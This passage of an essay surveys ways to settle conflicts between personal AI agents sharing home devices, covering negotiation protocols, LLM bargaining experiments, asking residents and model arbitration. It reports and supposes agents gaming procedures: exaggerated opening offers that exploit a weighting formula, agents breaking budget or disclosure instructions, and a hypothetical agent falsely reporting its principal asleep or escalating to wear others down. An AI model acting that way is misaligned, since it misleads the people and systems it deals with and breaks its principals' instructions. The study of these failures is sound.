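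Relaxation satisfied the two features' requirements better overall in both cases. It took 0.28 seconds on average, within the autopilot's half-second control cycle. But it couldn't guarantee the minimum requirements. Sometimes the second drone was already unable to avoid the boundary from its position, and no permitted relaxation helped. Chu and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed priority for critical functions where even a small reduction is unacceptable.

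The overall score was an average across the two features, so it treated them as equally important and had the same problem of scale as a sum of utilities. Personal agents would also have a reason to declare overly strict minimums. The organ delivery feature accepted no relaxation, so only the landing feature's requirements could be relaxed. Similarly, if Tom's agent declared that 21 degrees was essential, the whole compromise would have to come from relaxing Amir's limit on the bill. The tests involved drones, so they can't show whether flatmates would accept a temperature that a program calculated.

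### Devices with only two states

All these methods work best when a device has intermediate settings. A door can't be half locked, and a smart plug can't carry out the average of "on" and "off".

A majority vote is strategyproof when there are only two options, because a voter never gains by choosing the one they like less. But the losing side gets nothing, and if the same two flatmates always agree, the third loses every disagreement with them.

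Alternating between conflicting commands can sometimes produce a middle setting. Bocovich and Atlee's warning light blinks when one feature commands it on and another commands it off. An electric heater that runs for half of each hour keeps a room at an intermediate temperature because the room stores heat. Unlocking a front door for half of each hour doesn't provide an intermediate level of security, because a burglar needs only a few minutes. For devices like this, the residents can compromise on conditions instead, such as keeping the door locked while Ruth sleeps but opening it for anyone who lives there.

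## The case for letting the agents negotiate

A formula can only combine the requests it receives. The compromise of 20 degrees leaves Tom a little cold and Ruth a little warm. But Tom really wants to be warm at his desk, and setting the thermostat to 21 is only one way to do that. Supporters of negotiation want the agents to look for another way that suits everyone before anyone has to compromise.

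### The goal behind a command

*A Negotiation Protocol for a Telecommunications Service Provisioning Environment* describes a design for telephone networks that Griffeth and Velthuijsen first published in 1994. Each user has an agent that makes proposals and evaluates those of other agents, and a program called a negotiator passes the proposals between them. An agent that can't accept a proposal infers the other side's goal and offers a different way to achieve it.

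For example, one telephone feature shows the caller's number to the recipient, and another keeps a subscriber's number unlisted. A priority scheme would have to favour one of them. Griffeth and Velthuijsen assume that the recipient only wants to know who is calling, and that the caller is willing to give her name but not her number. The agents can then agree to display the name. This solution would fail if the recipient wanted the number in order to call back, so the agents need to infer the right goal.

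In their longer example, Olga calls Frank, who has forwarded his calls to Kate's telephone. Kate's telephone requires every caller to enter a key code, which Olga may not know. Whether she should need it depends on why Frank forwarded his calls and why Kate set up the code.

| Why Frank forwards his calls | Kate's key protects her telephone line | Kate's key protects Kate from unwanted callers |
|---|---|---|
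| Frank is at Kate's home | Key required | No key required |
| Frank wants Kate to handle his calls | Key required | Key required |

If Frank is visiting and Kate only wants to avoid unwanted callers, Olga's call doesn't concern Kate, and both features can serve their purpose without a key.

The agents find such solutions with a goal hierarchy, which has basic network operations at the bottom and users' goals above them. Two relations connect the levels. A goal is an abstraction of several others if achieving any one of them achieves it. For example, connecting Olga to Frank at any telephone achieves the goal of a call between them. A goal is a composition if it requires all its parts, as "connect with a key" requires both asking for the key and making the connection. Each user marks goals as acceptable or unacceptable, or leaves them unmarked.

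If Kate's key protects her line, the negotiation runs as follows.

1. Olga's agent proposes a call to Frank without specifying a telephone.
2. Frank's agent proposes connecting Olga's telephone to Kate's.
3. Kate's agent can't accept a connection without a key. It moves up the hierarchy to the goal of a call between Olga and Frank, which Kate hasn't ruled out, and back down to another way of achieving it. It proposes asking Olga for the key and then connecting her.
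4. Olga accepts any kind of call, so her agent agrees.

According to Griffeth and Velthuijsen, this search finds an agreement that achieves the caller's goal whenever one exists. If none exists, somebody has to relax a constraint, and Griffeth and Velthuijsen leave open how the agents should decide who.

### The same method at the thermostat

Suppose Tom's agent proposes 21 degrees from nine to five. Ruth is asleep after a night shift, so her agent can't accept more than 19. Part of a goal hierarchy for the flat could look like this.

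| Goal | How to achieve it |
|---|---|
| Tom is warm while he works | Heat the flat to 21 degrees **or** heat only his desk |
| Heat only his desk | Hold the flat at 19 degrees **and** run the electric heater in the living room |

Ruth's agent infers that the 21 degrees are meant to keep Tom warm and proposes using the heater instead. Tom's agent accepts, and neither resident has to put up with 20 degrees.

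However, the heater adds to the electricity bill, which Amir pays. Griffeth and Velthuijsen's design requires the system to be able to determine who must authorise each operation, which can include anyone billed for it. The negotiator would therefore also send the proposal to Amir's agent, which might reply that the heater may run only while Tom is at his desk. During the grid operator's evening cuts, the negotiator would also need to consult the operator's programme. Negotiation can thus cover the earlier conflict between the heater and the thermostat, but only if someone has recorded whom each operation affects.

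*Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026), an overview of research on heating controls, supports this kind of solution. It lists room- or person-specific alternatives among the design requirements for shared homes, but warns that no interface can make up for limited zoning. If Tom's desk were in Ruth's bedroom, the heater wouldn't help, and the agents would have to go back to negotiating the temperature.

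Reiff-Marganiec notes in *Policies* that the 1994 design ran on an experimental platform called Touring Machine, but that there was no conclusive report about its success. Telephone networks at the time also gave features no way to send messages to each other. MCP leaves a similar gap in the home because it connects an agent to devices but not to a flatmate's agent.

Language models may remove the need to write a goal hierarchy by hand, because they can process a reason such as "Tom is cold at his desk" and suggest alternatives. But understanding the other side isn't enough to bargain well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents modelled these preferences accurately but didn't reliably get a better outcome for their own side. They often conceded on what the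 other side valued without gaining on what mattered most to their own.

### Direct, indirect and arbitrated negotiation

Griffeth and Velthuijsen distinguish three forms of negotiation by the role of the third party.

| Form | Who looks for a solution | What a third party learns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The agents | Nothing, as there is no third party |
| Indirect | The agents, while a negotiator passes on and monitors their proposals | The proposals |
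| Arbitrated | The arbitrator alone | Each agent's complete instructions |

They give five reasons for involving a third-party negotiator. It can stop the agents from exchanging proposals endlessly, give new agents a single point of contact, and suggest solutions that worked in earlier negotiations. Different negotiators can specialise in different situations. A negotiator can also act as an "honest broker" and prepare an agreement that is about equally good for everyone.

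An arbitrator could do all of this too. Griffeth and Velthuijsen still prefer the indirect form, mainly because people may not want to share their preferences with a third party. Tom's agent could propose a warmer living room without disclosing Tom's health problem. Griffeth and Velthuijsen also prefer it because an agent can get better results by being smarter than the others. A telephone company with a clever agent may like that, but in the flat it means that the quality of Ruth's software could affect how well she sleeps.

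Later researchers moved towards arbitration. In *Policies for Feature Interaction Resolution*, Amer, Karmouch and colleagues (2000) built on the negotiating-agents approach but let an arbitrator agent choose the action with the highest suitability score. In their example, a user is on a long-distance call with a score of 0.81 when another long-distance call arrives. The new call scores higher, at 0.9, so the user hears a call-waiting tone. A local call would score 0.6 and go to the answering machine. The user can adjust the scores, but the agents no longer search for an option that satisfies both sides.

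### Bargaining over generators and batteries

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to settle a conflict between language-model agents. The team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, simulated an electricity grid with two diesel generators, two large batteries and three solar installations. Two agents, both running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, represented control programs with opposing aims.

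The cost agent tried to supply power as cheaply as possible, while the resilience agent tried to save fuel and keep the batteries charged for emergencies. The researchers chose an hour when these aims conflicted over both the generators and the batteries. The cost agent's ideal was to run the generators at their full 600 kilowatts and discharge the batteries at 337.5 kilowatts. The resilience agent's ideal was to leave the generators off and charge the batteries at the same rate.

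In the bilateral mode, the agents exchanged offers directly. In the mediator mode, another agent collected their proposals and returned a compromise. The procedural mode replaced this mediator with a fixed formula. The team ran 20 trials of each mode and scored how close each agent came, on average, to its ideal outcome, from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

| Mode | Cost score | Resilience score |
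|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Procedural | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every mode beat the midpoint for both agents, though the mediator barely did so on cost. This was possible because the cost agent's objective depended more on the batteries than on diesel, so it gave up generator power and held out for battery power. In one bilateral trial, the agents agreed after five rounds to leave the generators off and discharge the batteries at a total of 235 kilowatts. In a mediated trial, agreement took nine rounds.

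Poudel and colleagues also compared the modes on three criteria. An outcome is efficient if neither agent could do better without the other doing worse, consistent if repeated trials produce similar results, and fair if both agents fall equally short of their ideals. Bilateral negotiation reached efficient outcomes, but they varied widely and often favored one agent. More structure made the results more consistent and fairer but less efficient.

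Averaging the scores hides some of this unfairness. The gap between the two agents is 0.07 in both the bilateral and the procedural mode, presumably because some bilateral trials favoured cost and others favoured resilience, which partly cancelled out. A household might accept a slightly worse average in return for consistency, since being too warm one day does little to make up for being too cold the day before.

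One procedural trial reached its ten-round limit without agreement. The cost agent kept proposing to discharge the batteries, and the resilience agent kept proposing to charge them. The resilience agent reduced its "flexibility factor", which controlled how far it would move towards the compromise, from 0.3 to 0.02. The program then imposed the last weighted average as the default.

The experiment covered one hour on one simulated grid, with the same language model on both sides. The instructions also discouraged stubbornness by warning the cost agent that it would "not be considered in the future" if the negotiation failed, a threat that a landlord's agent in a real flat would not face.

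### How an exaggerated opening can pay

The formula in the procedural mode gives more weight to agents that compromise. In each round, the result for two agents is

c = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are their proposals and w₁ and w₂ their weights. Both weights are 1 in the opening round. After that, agent i's weight is

wᵢ = (distance from its opening proposal to the previous result) / (distance from its current proposal to the previous result).

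An agent that has closed most of the gap gets a high weight. If an agent proposes exactly the previous result, its weight becomes infinite and the negotiation ends.

The formula is weak because it measures movement from the opening proposal, which may not be honest. In the following test, which uses invented numbers, agent A's ideal value is 0 and agent B's is 10.

| | Both open honestly | B exaggerates |
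|---|---|---|
| Opening proposals | 0 and 10 | 0 and 20 |
| Result of the opening round | 5 | 10 |
| Next proposals | 2 and 8 | 2 and 12 |
| Weights | 5/3 and 5/3 | 10/8 = 1.25 and 10/2 = 5 |
| New result | 5 | (1.25 × 2 + 5 × 12) / 6.25 = 10 |

B gets its ideal outcome by opening at 20, so the formula is not strategyproof. B has also moved 8 points while A has moved only 2, so someone who checked the log afterwards might conclude that A had been the less cooperative agent, even though B's latest proposal is still beyond B's own ideal.

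The experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because the researchers instructed the agents to open with their true optimum. Tom's agent would have no such instruction. In other experiments, language models have opened with extreme offers even when their bargaining position gave them no reason to. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that sellers in a weak position still asked for extremely high prices, and that final prices clustered at the edges of the range both sides could accept. Cosentino and colleagues likewise found that opening offers largely determined the final agreement and mattered more than what the two sides valued.

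### How much an agent should reveal

To look for alternatives, an agent needs some knowledge of what the other side wants, but that knowledge can also help it demand more. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten language models in simulated trades. Two copies of the same model exchanged goods, and each tried to maximise its own gain. In one condition, each agent knew only how the other ranked the goods. In another, each knew exactly how much the other valued them.

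With two kinds of goods, the exact values reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 percent. Where the second agent had more opportunity to exploit the other, GPT-6 Sol's agents made more than twice as many counter-offers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. With ten kinds of goods, good trades were harder to find, so exact values helped nine of the ten models.

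This suggests that the agents in the flat should start by sharing rankings. Tom's agent could share that he cares more about a warm desk than a warm kitchen without revealing the lowest temperature he would tolerate. If the negotiation also covered the battery, the car charger and the month's bill, sharing more detail might be worth the risk.

Some agents reveal too much even when their instructions advise against it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told buyers' agents not to disclose the budget unless necessary. Many disclosed it as soon as the seller's agent asked, and some then paid more than the listed retail price.

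### When one side has the better model

Several experiments have tested whether people with weaker models get worse deals. Zhu and colleagues had agents negotiate the prices of real products, and compared unevenly matched pairs with pairs in which both agents used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. Buyers with weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more. Sellers with weaker models earned 9.5 percent less on average, and the largest drop was 14 percent, with GPT-3.5. The weakest models also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, exceeded its budget in almost 12 percent of cases.

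Those models are old, and the purchases were only simulated. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and real belongings. In December 2025, agents for 69 of the company's employees bought and sold items without asking the employees to approve each deal. Anthropic ran four parallel markets, one of which determined what people actually exchanged. In two others, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

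For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was only $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. In one case, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

The people with the weaker model didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. A resident who kept losing half a degree to a flatmate's better agent might therefore not blame the agent or their instructions.

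However, paying for a more capable model doesn't guarantee a better result. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a payment. When both models came from the same company, the stronger one did better. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent of the joint gain and GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average. When GPT-5.2 was the buyer, it got 52.3 percent and GPT-5-mini earned $680. But in negotiations between leading models from different companies, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent as a seller, even though it had performed well on other measures.

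The agents' patience mattered more than the model. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's gains would shrink with delay, and the more patient side usually got more. The tested factors together explained only 15 percent of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation. A principal can easily specify patience in the agent's instructions. Tom could tell his agent to act as though he were in no hurry, even if he was already cold.

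The results of these sales don't translate directly into degrees. Flatmates also negotiate with each other repeatedly and may prefer a good relationship to a small advantage, but their agents will take that into account only if somebody tells them to.

### Mediators, limits and defaults

Supporters of negotiation can respond to these problems by changing the procedure, for example by having a mediator look for the best deal for everyone. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in 30 of their markets, using four models. The mediator proposed a trade, which took effect only if both agents accepted it. The mediator came close to the maximum total gain when it had exact information about both sides. When it had only rankings or less, direct negotiation did better, because the agents could learn about each other as they talked.

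A mediator is therefore most useful when the residents trust it with information they might not give each other. Griffeth and Velthuijsen rejected arbitration because it requires the same trust. The mediator in this test also maximised the total gain, which doesn't ensure an equal split.

Limits on offers are easier to introduce. In *Negotiating Comfort* (2025), a simulation of families who share a heater, a language model sometimes suggested temperatures such as 1 or 100 degrees until the researchers gave it a reference. A program can reject such offers without understanding the dispute. Liang and Xu recommend a similar check for contracts. Although their instructions forbade it, the weakest group of models accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest models never did.

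Limits can also protect people who have no agent in the negotiation. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes a hypothetical office where a grid agent offers to pay for a reduction in power demand. The building operator's agent plans a larger reduction than requested, because the payment rises with the amount saved. A program checks the plan's physical effects before it is carried out, and no agreement may let occupied rooms exceed 28 degrees. In the flat, a similar rule could prevent Tom's and Amir's agents from agreeing on a temperature that would make a sleeping guest ill.

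Limits only partly prevent exaggeration, though. Suppose the weighted formula accepts proposals from 0 to 10, A's ideal is 0 and B's is 7. If both open at their ideals and then move to 2 and 5, the result is 3.5. If B instead opens at 10 and moves to 7, while A still moves to 2, the result is 4.5. B has stayed within the limits and moved the result 1 point closer to its ideal.

Giving everyone the same model would remove one source of inequality. A household could agree on this for its residents, but the battery vendor and the grid operator would still choose their own. Identical models can also reach very unequal deals. In Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations, two copies of Grok 4.7 were given each other's exact values and could exchange up to six messages. On average, the seller got 98.7 percent of the gain when it made the opening offer, but only 17.4 percent when the buyer opened.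 So the agents would also have to take turns making the opening offer.

The remaining safeguard is a default that applies if the talks fail. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested such a default with three language-model representatives, each acting for a different group. One representative put a single plan to a vote, and every group received a fallback payoff if the plan failed. In games with conflicting interests, GPT-4.1's representatives passed 15 of 24 plans under majority rule, and all 15 left at least one group worse off than the fallback. When the vote had to be unanimous, they passed only two plans, both of which benefited every group.

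The veto prevented harm, but it also left many good agreements unused. In one game with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative, who controlled the ballot, instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it. Everyone got the fallback, although all three groups would have gained from the plan the second representative requested.

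When Ali showed the proposing representative how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 in 60 games. A negotiator in the flat could display the same count if the agents truthfully reported which plans they preferred to the default.

The default also affects the bargaining. If the thermostat stays at 21 degrees until the agents agree, Tom's agent has less reason to compromise than Ruth's. A default of 19 gives Ruth's agent that advantage. The residents could choose a different default for each situation, such as 19 degrees while Ruth sleeps and 21 while Tom works, but they would have to decide in advance who gets the advantage when the two overlap.

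## The case for asking the people concerned

Even agents that negotiate well need the residents to choose a default in case negotiation fails. Supporters of asking would involve the residents sooner. They see a conflict between two principals as a disagreement between people, and they think an agent that runs into one should pause and escalate (pass the conflict to a person or a higher authority) instead of settling it automatically. Tom may not know that Ruth is asleep, and once he does, he may decide to put on a jumper, which would end the conflict without any arbitration.

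*Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* points out that ASHRAE 55 and ISO 7730, two standards for indoor comfort, provide reference conditions but don't determine whose preference should govern a shared home. A mother interviewed by Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) for *You Can't Just Automate It* raised the same question about smart devices: "When everyone wants to control the same device, who should it listen to?" She thought the family had to agree first on when to use the air conditioner and what temperature felt comfortable.

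Hong and colleagues visited 21 Taiwanese families with children aged 7 to 12, many of whom had voice assistants. One couple disagreed about the water heater. The husband capped it at 42 degrees because he thought it wasteful to heat water and then mix it with cold. In winter his wife raised it to 50, and he lowered it again when his shower was too hot. A program could have calculated a compromise of 46, but that wouldn't have addressed her feeling that he didn't respect the temperature she wanted. The couple didn't reach an agreement on their own either. She eventually gave in and got used to adjusting the temperature before each shower.

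### How well one rule predicts what people want

In *A User-Centric Evaluation of Smart Home Resolution Approaches for Conflicts Between Routines*, Zaidi, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied whether any automatic rule would satisfy people when two routines need the same device. They identified 27 strategies and tested ten. Some of these stop or delay a whole routine, while others skip only the conflicting command.

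The team surveyed people online in September 2021 and kept 116 of 197 responses after quality checks. Each participant read four of 20 scenarios and rated the possible outcomes from 1 (unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied).

Of participants' 3,136 ratings of the outcomes, 63 percent were positive and 17 percent negative. On average, participants were most satisfied when the system stopped the running routine in favour of the new one, and least satisfied when it cancelled the new one. But every strategy averaged between neutral and slightly satisfied, and the uncertainty ranges mostly overlapped.

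In nearly half of the scenarios, participants clearly preferred one outcome, but the strategy behind it varied. For example, two participants wanted a work meeting to take precedence, but one meeting was already under way and the other interrupted a running routine. A rule that always favours the newer routine would have satisfied only the second participant. Knowing people's values helped only partly. Two other participants wanted to keep to their daily schedules, yet one gave ratings of 4 and 5 to outcomes that the other rated 2.

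A statistical model based on the strategy and the scenario explained about 3 percent of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.03), so a designer who knows both still can't predict how satisfied a particular resident will be. Careless answers may account for some of the unexplained variation. The team discarded 81 responses because people had finished too quickly or had contradicted what they had said about themselves earlier, but it may have missed other careless responses.

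The survey is stronger evidence against a single automatic rule than for asking the people concerned. None of the ten strategies involved asking anyone, so participants could not choose that option. They also imagined living alone. Zaidi and colleagues expect shared homes to be harder, since one resident may want the air conditioning on while another has asthma and wants it off.

### Who controls a shared home

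An agent that asks "the user" will usually reach the person who set up the system. In *Who's In Control?* (2019), Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner found that tensions between people sharing control of a smart home arise when someone chooses and installs a device, during everyday use, when something goes wrong, and over the long term. According to *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), many of these tensions came from differences in power, technical skill and interest.

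Geeng and Roesner call the person in charge the "smart home driver". *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) explains that this person has a prominent role when something breaks and controls other residents' access to the devices. More technically skilled residents can also see more of what the devices and the other people in the home are doing. In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish "pilot users", who add new functions to the home, from "passenger users", who don't.

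Several of the Taiwanese families had this problem. One woman's husband had introduced most of the devices, and she could change the air conditioner's schedule only on his phone. Another man sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't turn on the lights through the voice assistant in the morning, and she thought the assistant was broken.

Who controls a device depends partly on whose home it is in. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK and AI-driven home devices, found that people who were passive subjects of such devices at work became administrators in their own homes, where they managed settings and access to protect relatives and visitors. Men configured the devices and set the permissions more often than women did.

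If the landlord installed the flat's thermostat and registered the account, the thermostat could send its question to the landlord's phone without Tom and Ruth knowing. Asking would then have the same result as ranking the landlord first.

### Settling disputes by talking

In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) tested whether residents want software to regulate access at all. They gave seven households near Seattle an app with several kinds of restrictions. A household could, for example, stop a guest from using devices remotely, or let a child use one only when a parent was nearby. Someone without permission could send a request, and a more privileged resident would get a notification and could approve or deny it. Nineteen people took part for about a month.

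Most households tried the restrictions for a few days and then chose the least restrictive settings. The exception was a group of three roommates who reserved each bedroom's lights for its occupant and never tried to operate one another's. Participants most often attributed the permissive settings to their trust in each other and their reliance on the household's existing norms. They also found remote control too convenient to restrict, because they often forgot to turn off the lights.

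Conversation was common in a larger sample too. The final version of *You, Me, and IoT* (Apthorpe et al., 2022) reports interviews with 13 people and a survey of 508. Discussing appropriate use was the most common way to settle disputes over devices.

These findings support asking, but mainly in homes where people get along. Zeng and Roesner recruited through advertisements aimed at smart-home enthusiasts and excluded openly hostile relationships from their design. Even in their study, one woman gave her husband a child's access level after he had accidentally paired some devices more than once.

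Personal agents also weaken the norms that made restrictions unnecessary. A roommate knows not to switch off someone else's bedroom light, but an agent told to save electricity might do it. Zeng and Roesner suggest that a system could detect a command that might violate a household norm, ask "Are you sure?" and give a reason. If an agent is acting on its own, the question would have to go to the person it serves, since the agent could just answer yes.

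Such a check also has to cover every route to the device. In the trial, people could bypass the app's restrictions by giving commands through an Amazon Echo. One participant used this to give her mother-in-law access without installing the app.

### What asking costs

Many people don't want to discuss every conflict. *MAP* (2025) tested language-model agents that make plans for several people at once. Participants said resolving conflicts between people was mentally and emotionally draining, and one called it "a huge relief" that the system did it. When the stakes were high, they wanted the system to suggest a solution and people to confirm or adjust it. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), a study of a shared household AI assistant, a neurodivergent participant asked for a way to lock settings so that a sister couldn't change them. A new conversation each time wouldn't provide that lasting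 right.

An agent that relays a question can still spare people some friction. Parents in Hong and colleagues' study were tired of reminding their children to turn things off. When one mother asked her son whether a robot would be more effective than her reminders, he said it would, "because it is not a person".

But messages add up quickly. One participant in the Seattle trial received four notifications whenever someone came through the front door, because the doorbell and a door sensor both reported it. In the earlier example, Tom's and Ruth's agents sent 12 conflicting commands an hour as they kept reversing each other's setting. If each command triggered a question, the residents would get 96 questions in an eight-hour working day.

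After the first few requests, Tom would probably approve the rest without reading them. The log would then show that a person had authorised every change, including those nobody had considered. SHACR's rule repairs have the same weakness because they depend on a user's approval. None of these studies measured how often people approve requests out of habit. The Seattle trial also provides little evidence on response times, because households soon removed the restrictions that would have produced requests.

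Waiting for an answer also causes delay. As with batching, this matters less for heating than for a locked door. An answer that arrives at seven is useless if the grid operator needed the reduction at six.

Some principals can't answer. Ruth is asleep for much of the day, and waking her to ask about her sleep would disrupt it. The battery vendor and the grid operator are organisations, so a question about one flat might end up in a customer-service queue. Their agents need authority to make small concessions. Otherwise only the residents will be asked, and they can only give way or refuse.

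Asking can also produce no new information. If Tom's agent asks him whether he wants 21 degrees and Ruth's asks her whether she wants 19, both will say yes. Each agent then has its principal's explicit approval, but the conflict remains. A higher-ranking resident could resolve it, as in Kratos+, but only if the household accepts the ranking.

### Designing the question

A system can ask people about some conflicts and settle others by rule. *Routine Creation in Multi-User Contexts* (Barricelli and Fogli, 2023) describes an Amazon Alexa prototype that checks new routines against existing ones. The assistant applies a fixed rule when two routines clearly overlap, and asks the person creating the new routine when they only might. For example, one routine plays music and another turns on the television ten minutes later in the same room. The assistant can't predict how long the music will last,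 so it leaves the decision to the user.

The fixed rule uses each person's ranking of nine motives, such as work, rest and saving energy. The routine whose motive is higher in its creator's ranking wins. If the motives rank equally, the assistant compares the users' age groups, and if those are the same, it keeps the routine created first. Suppose Tom ranks work highest, Ruth ranks rest highest, and both are in the 26–70 age group. Tom's heating routine for work and Ruth's for rest tie on motive and age, so the assistant keeps whichever was created first.

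A family of three and a group of four housemates completed their tasks with the prototype and liked it, but this test is too small to show that the rule is fair. The assistant also asks people in the wrong cases to suit the flat. It asks when it can't determine whether there is a conflict, but when there definitely is one, it can delete someone's routine and notify them afterwards.

A household could instead ask when a wrong guess would be costly. In symbols, an agent should ask if

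p × h > c,

where p is the probability that its guess is wrong, h the harm before anyone could correct it, and c the cost of the interruption. With invented numbers, if an agent has a 40 percent chance of being wrong about half a degree, and the mistake would cost 2 points of discomfort, the expected harm is 0.8. That doesn't justify an interruption that costs 3. If it has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about turning off the heating for a freezing weekend, and the damage would be worth 100, the expected harm is 10, so it should ask. If Ruth is asleep and waking her costs 30, the agent should leave the heating on and ask later.

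As with utility scores, each agent can exaggerate the harm to its own principal. A short list of rules that the residents have agreed on would be easier to check. The rules could require agents to ask the people concerned before making any change that lasts more than a day, costs someone else more than €5 or can't be undone, and let the agents settle the rest.

The question should go to everyone whose comfort, money or access the decision affects, not only to the account holder. It should describe the other side's request so that people can weigh it, which a bare request for approval doesn't let them do. Tom might be asked, "Ruth's agent asks for 19 degrees until four. Do you still want 21?" The question can leave out that Ruth works nights if she hasn't agreed to share that.

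While the device waits for people to reply, it needs a temporary setting. Keeping the current one is simple, but whoever benefits from it has little reason to reply. Participants in Zaidi and colleagues' study were also least satisfied, on average, when the system let the running routine finish and cancelled the new one. The household could choose a temporary setting for each device and a deadline after which a different one applies. For example, the thermostat might keep its current setting for an hour, then move to the midpoint between the two requests.

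Remembering people's answers saves the most interruptions, but an agent can easily apply an answer too broadly. One father in Taiwan had scheduled the air conditioner in his daughter's bedroom, but she didn't fall asleep at the same time every night. Her mother had to wait and turn on the automatic shut-off herself, and often forgot. A stored answer should therefore cover only the situation in which people gave it. Hong and colleagues also suggest that a system show whose comfort a setting serves, record who changed it and why, and periodically ask people to confirm defaults.

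### A broken heater

Suppose the heater at Tom's desk stops working one winter morning. Ruth has just gone to bed after a night shift, and the agreed default while she sleeps is 19 degrees.

| Time | Event | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Tom's agent requests 21. Ruth's agent refuses anything above 19. | 19 |
| 9:01 | The gateway asks Tom whether he can manage with 19 until four. It doesn't wake Ruth. | 19 |
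| 9:05 | Tom replies that he can today, but not for the rest of the week. | 19 |
| 16:00 | Ruth is awake, so her limit no longer applies. The gateway asks all three residents what to do until the heater works again. | 21 |
| 16:20 | Ruth offers 20 because she can use a thinner duvet. Tom accepts, and Amir agrees to the extra cost. | 21 |
| Next day, 9:00 | Ruth is asleep again. The gateway applies the agreement without asking. | 20 |

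Ruth's agent had treated 19 degrees as a firm limit because it had no information about the duvet. A formula could also have produced 20, but it couldn't have shown that Ruth would still sleep well. The agreement covers only days when Ruth is asleep and the heater is broken, and it expires after two weeks in case nobody remembers to cancel it.

A frost limit, such as the 8 degrees suggested earlier, should override this procedure, because a pipe could burst while the gateway waited for a reply.

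Asking meant that Tom spent seven hours in a room two degrees colder than he wanted. That is tolerable once, but Ruth's agent could exploit the delay by reporting that she is asleep whenever Tom wants more heat. Tom's agent could escalate every small disagreement until Ruth gave in to stop the messages. The household could limit each agent to a few questions a day and let everyone see how often each one had refused or escalated. If that record showed Ruth's agent reporting her asleep for sixteen hours a day, Tom could raise it with her.

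## Can a language model be trusted to arbitrate?

Ruth's thinner duvet ended the dispute over the broken heater, a detail that no formula or ranking accounts for. A language model could consider such a detail even if nobody had planned for it, so some designers want a model to judge conflicts. Others would let the model interpret the situation and suggest a settlement, but leave the decision to fixed code, which always gives the same answer for the same input.

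*S5-SHB Agent* (Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues, 2026) argues that no fixed condition can cover every combination of events, such as a smoke alarm that coincides with a power surge. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) objects that nobody can replay a model's decision to check it, and that agents can sway a model by overstating their confidence. Home prototypes are also divided. In HearthNet, Zhan and colleagues let a language model decide which commands get a lease, while Marghalani and colleagues let theirs only suggest repairs, which a user must approve.

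### A model between fixed rules

S5-SHB, which Rangila and colleagues released in March 2026, combines both approaches. Its ten agents have different jobs, such as safety, health, energy and climate. When two of them send different commands to the same device, the system goes through up to four stages.

1. **Safety override.** If one command comes from the safety agent, it wins.
2. **Model judgment.** Otherwise, a language model receives both commands, the device readings, the residents' preferences and the agents' priorities, and picks a winner.
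3. **Past performance.** If the model fails to produce a decision, a program compares scores based on the agents' records.
4. **Fixed priority.** As a last resort, the agent with the highest priority wins.

The model therefore decides every ordinary conflict while it is working. The safety agent is also a model, and a false alarm from it would override every other agent. Simpler rules in the device layer respond to smoke and gas before any agent does.

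The score in the third stage is

S = 0.6 × a × (1 − 0.5 × c) + 0.4 × π,

where a is the agent's acceptance rate, c its conflict rate and π its priority. For an agent with an acceptance rate of 0.8, a conflict rate of 0.2 and a priority of 0.5, this gives

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.432 + 0.2 = 0.632.

The climate agent has a default priority of 0.5, and the energy agent has 0.6. If the energy agent had the same conflict rate but an acceptance rate of only 0.5, it would score 0.51 and lose, so a good record can outweigh a higher default priority.

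### Does a good record reward past winners?

If losing a conflict counts as a rejection, the score favours agents that already win more often. Suppose two agents each have a priority of 0.5 and ten past decisions, two of which led to conflicts. The system accepted eight of agent A's decisions and seven of agent B's. The agents then clash ten more times, and the system uses the score to settle every conflict.

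| | Acceptance rate | Conflict rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 8/10 | 2/10 | 0.632 |
| B before | 7/10 | 2/10 | 0.578 |
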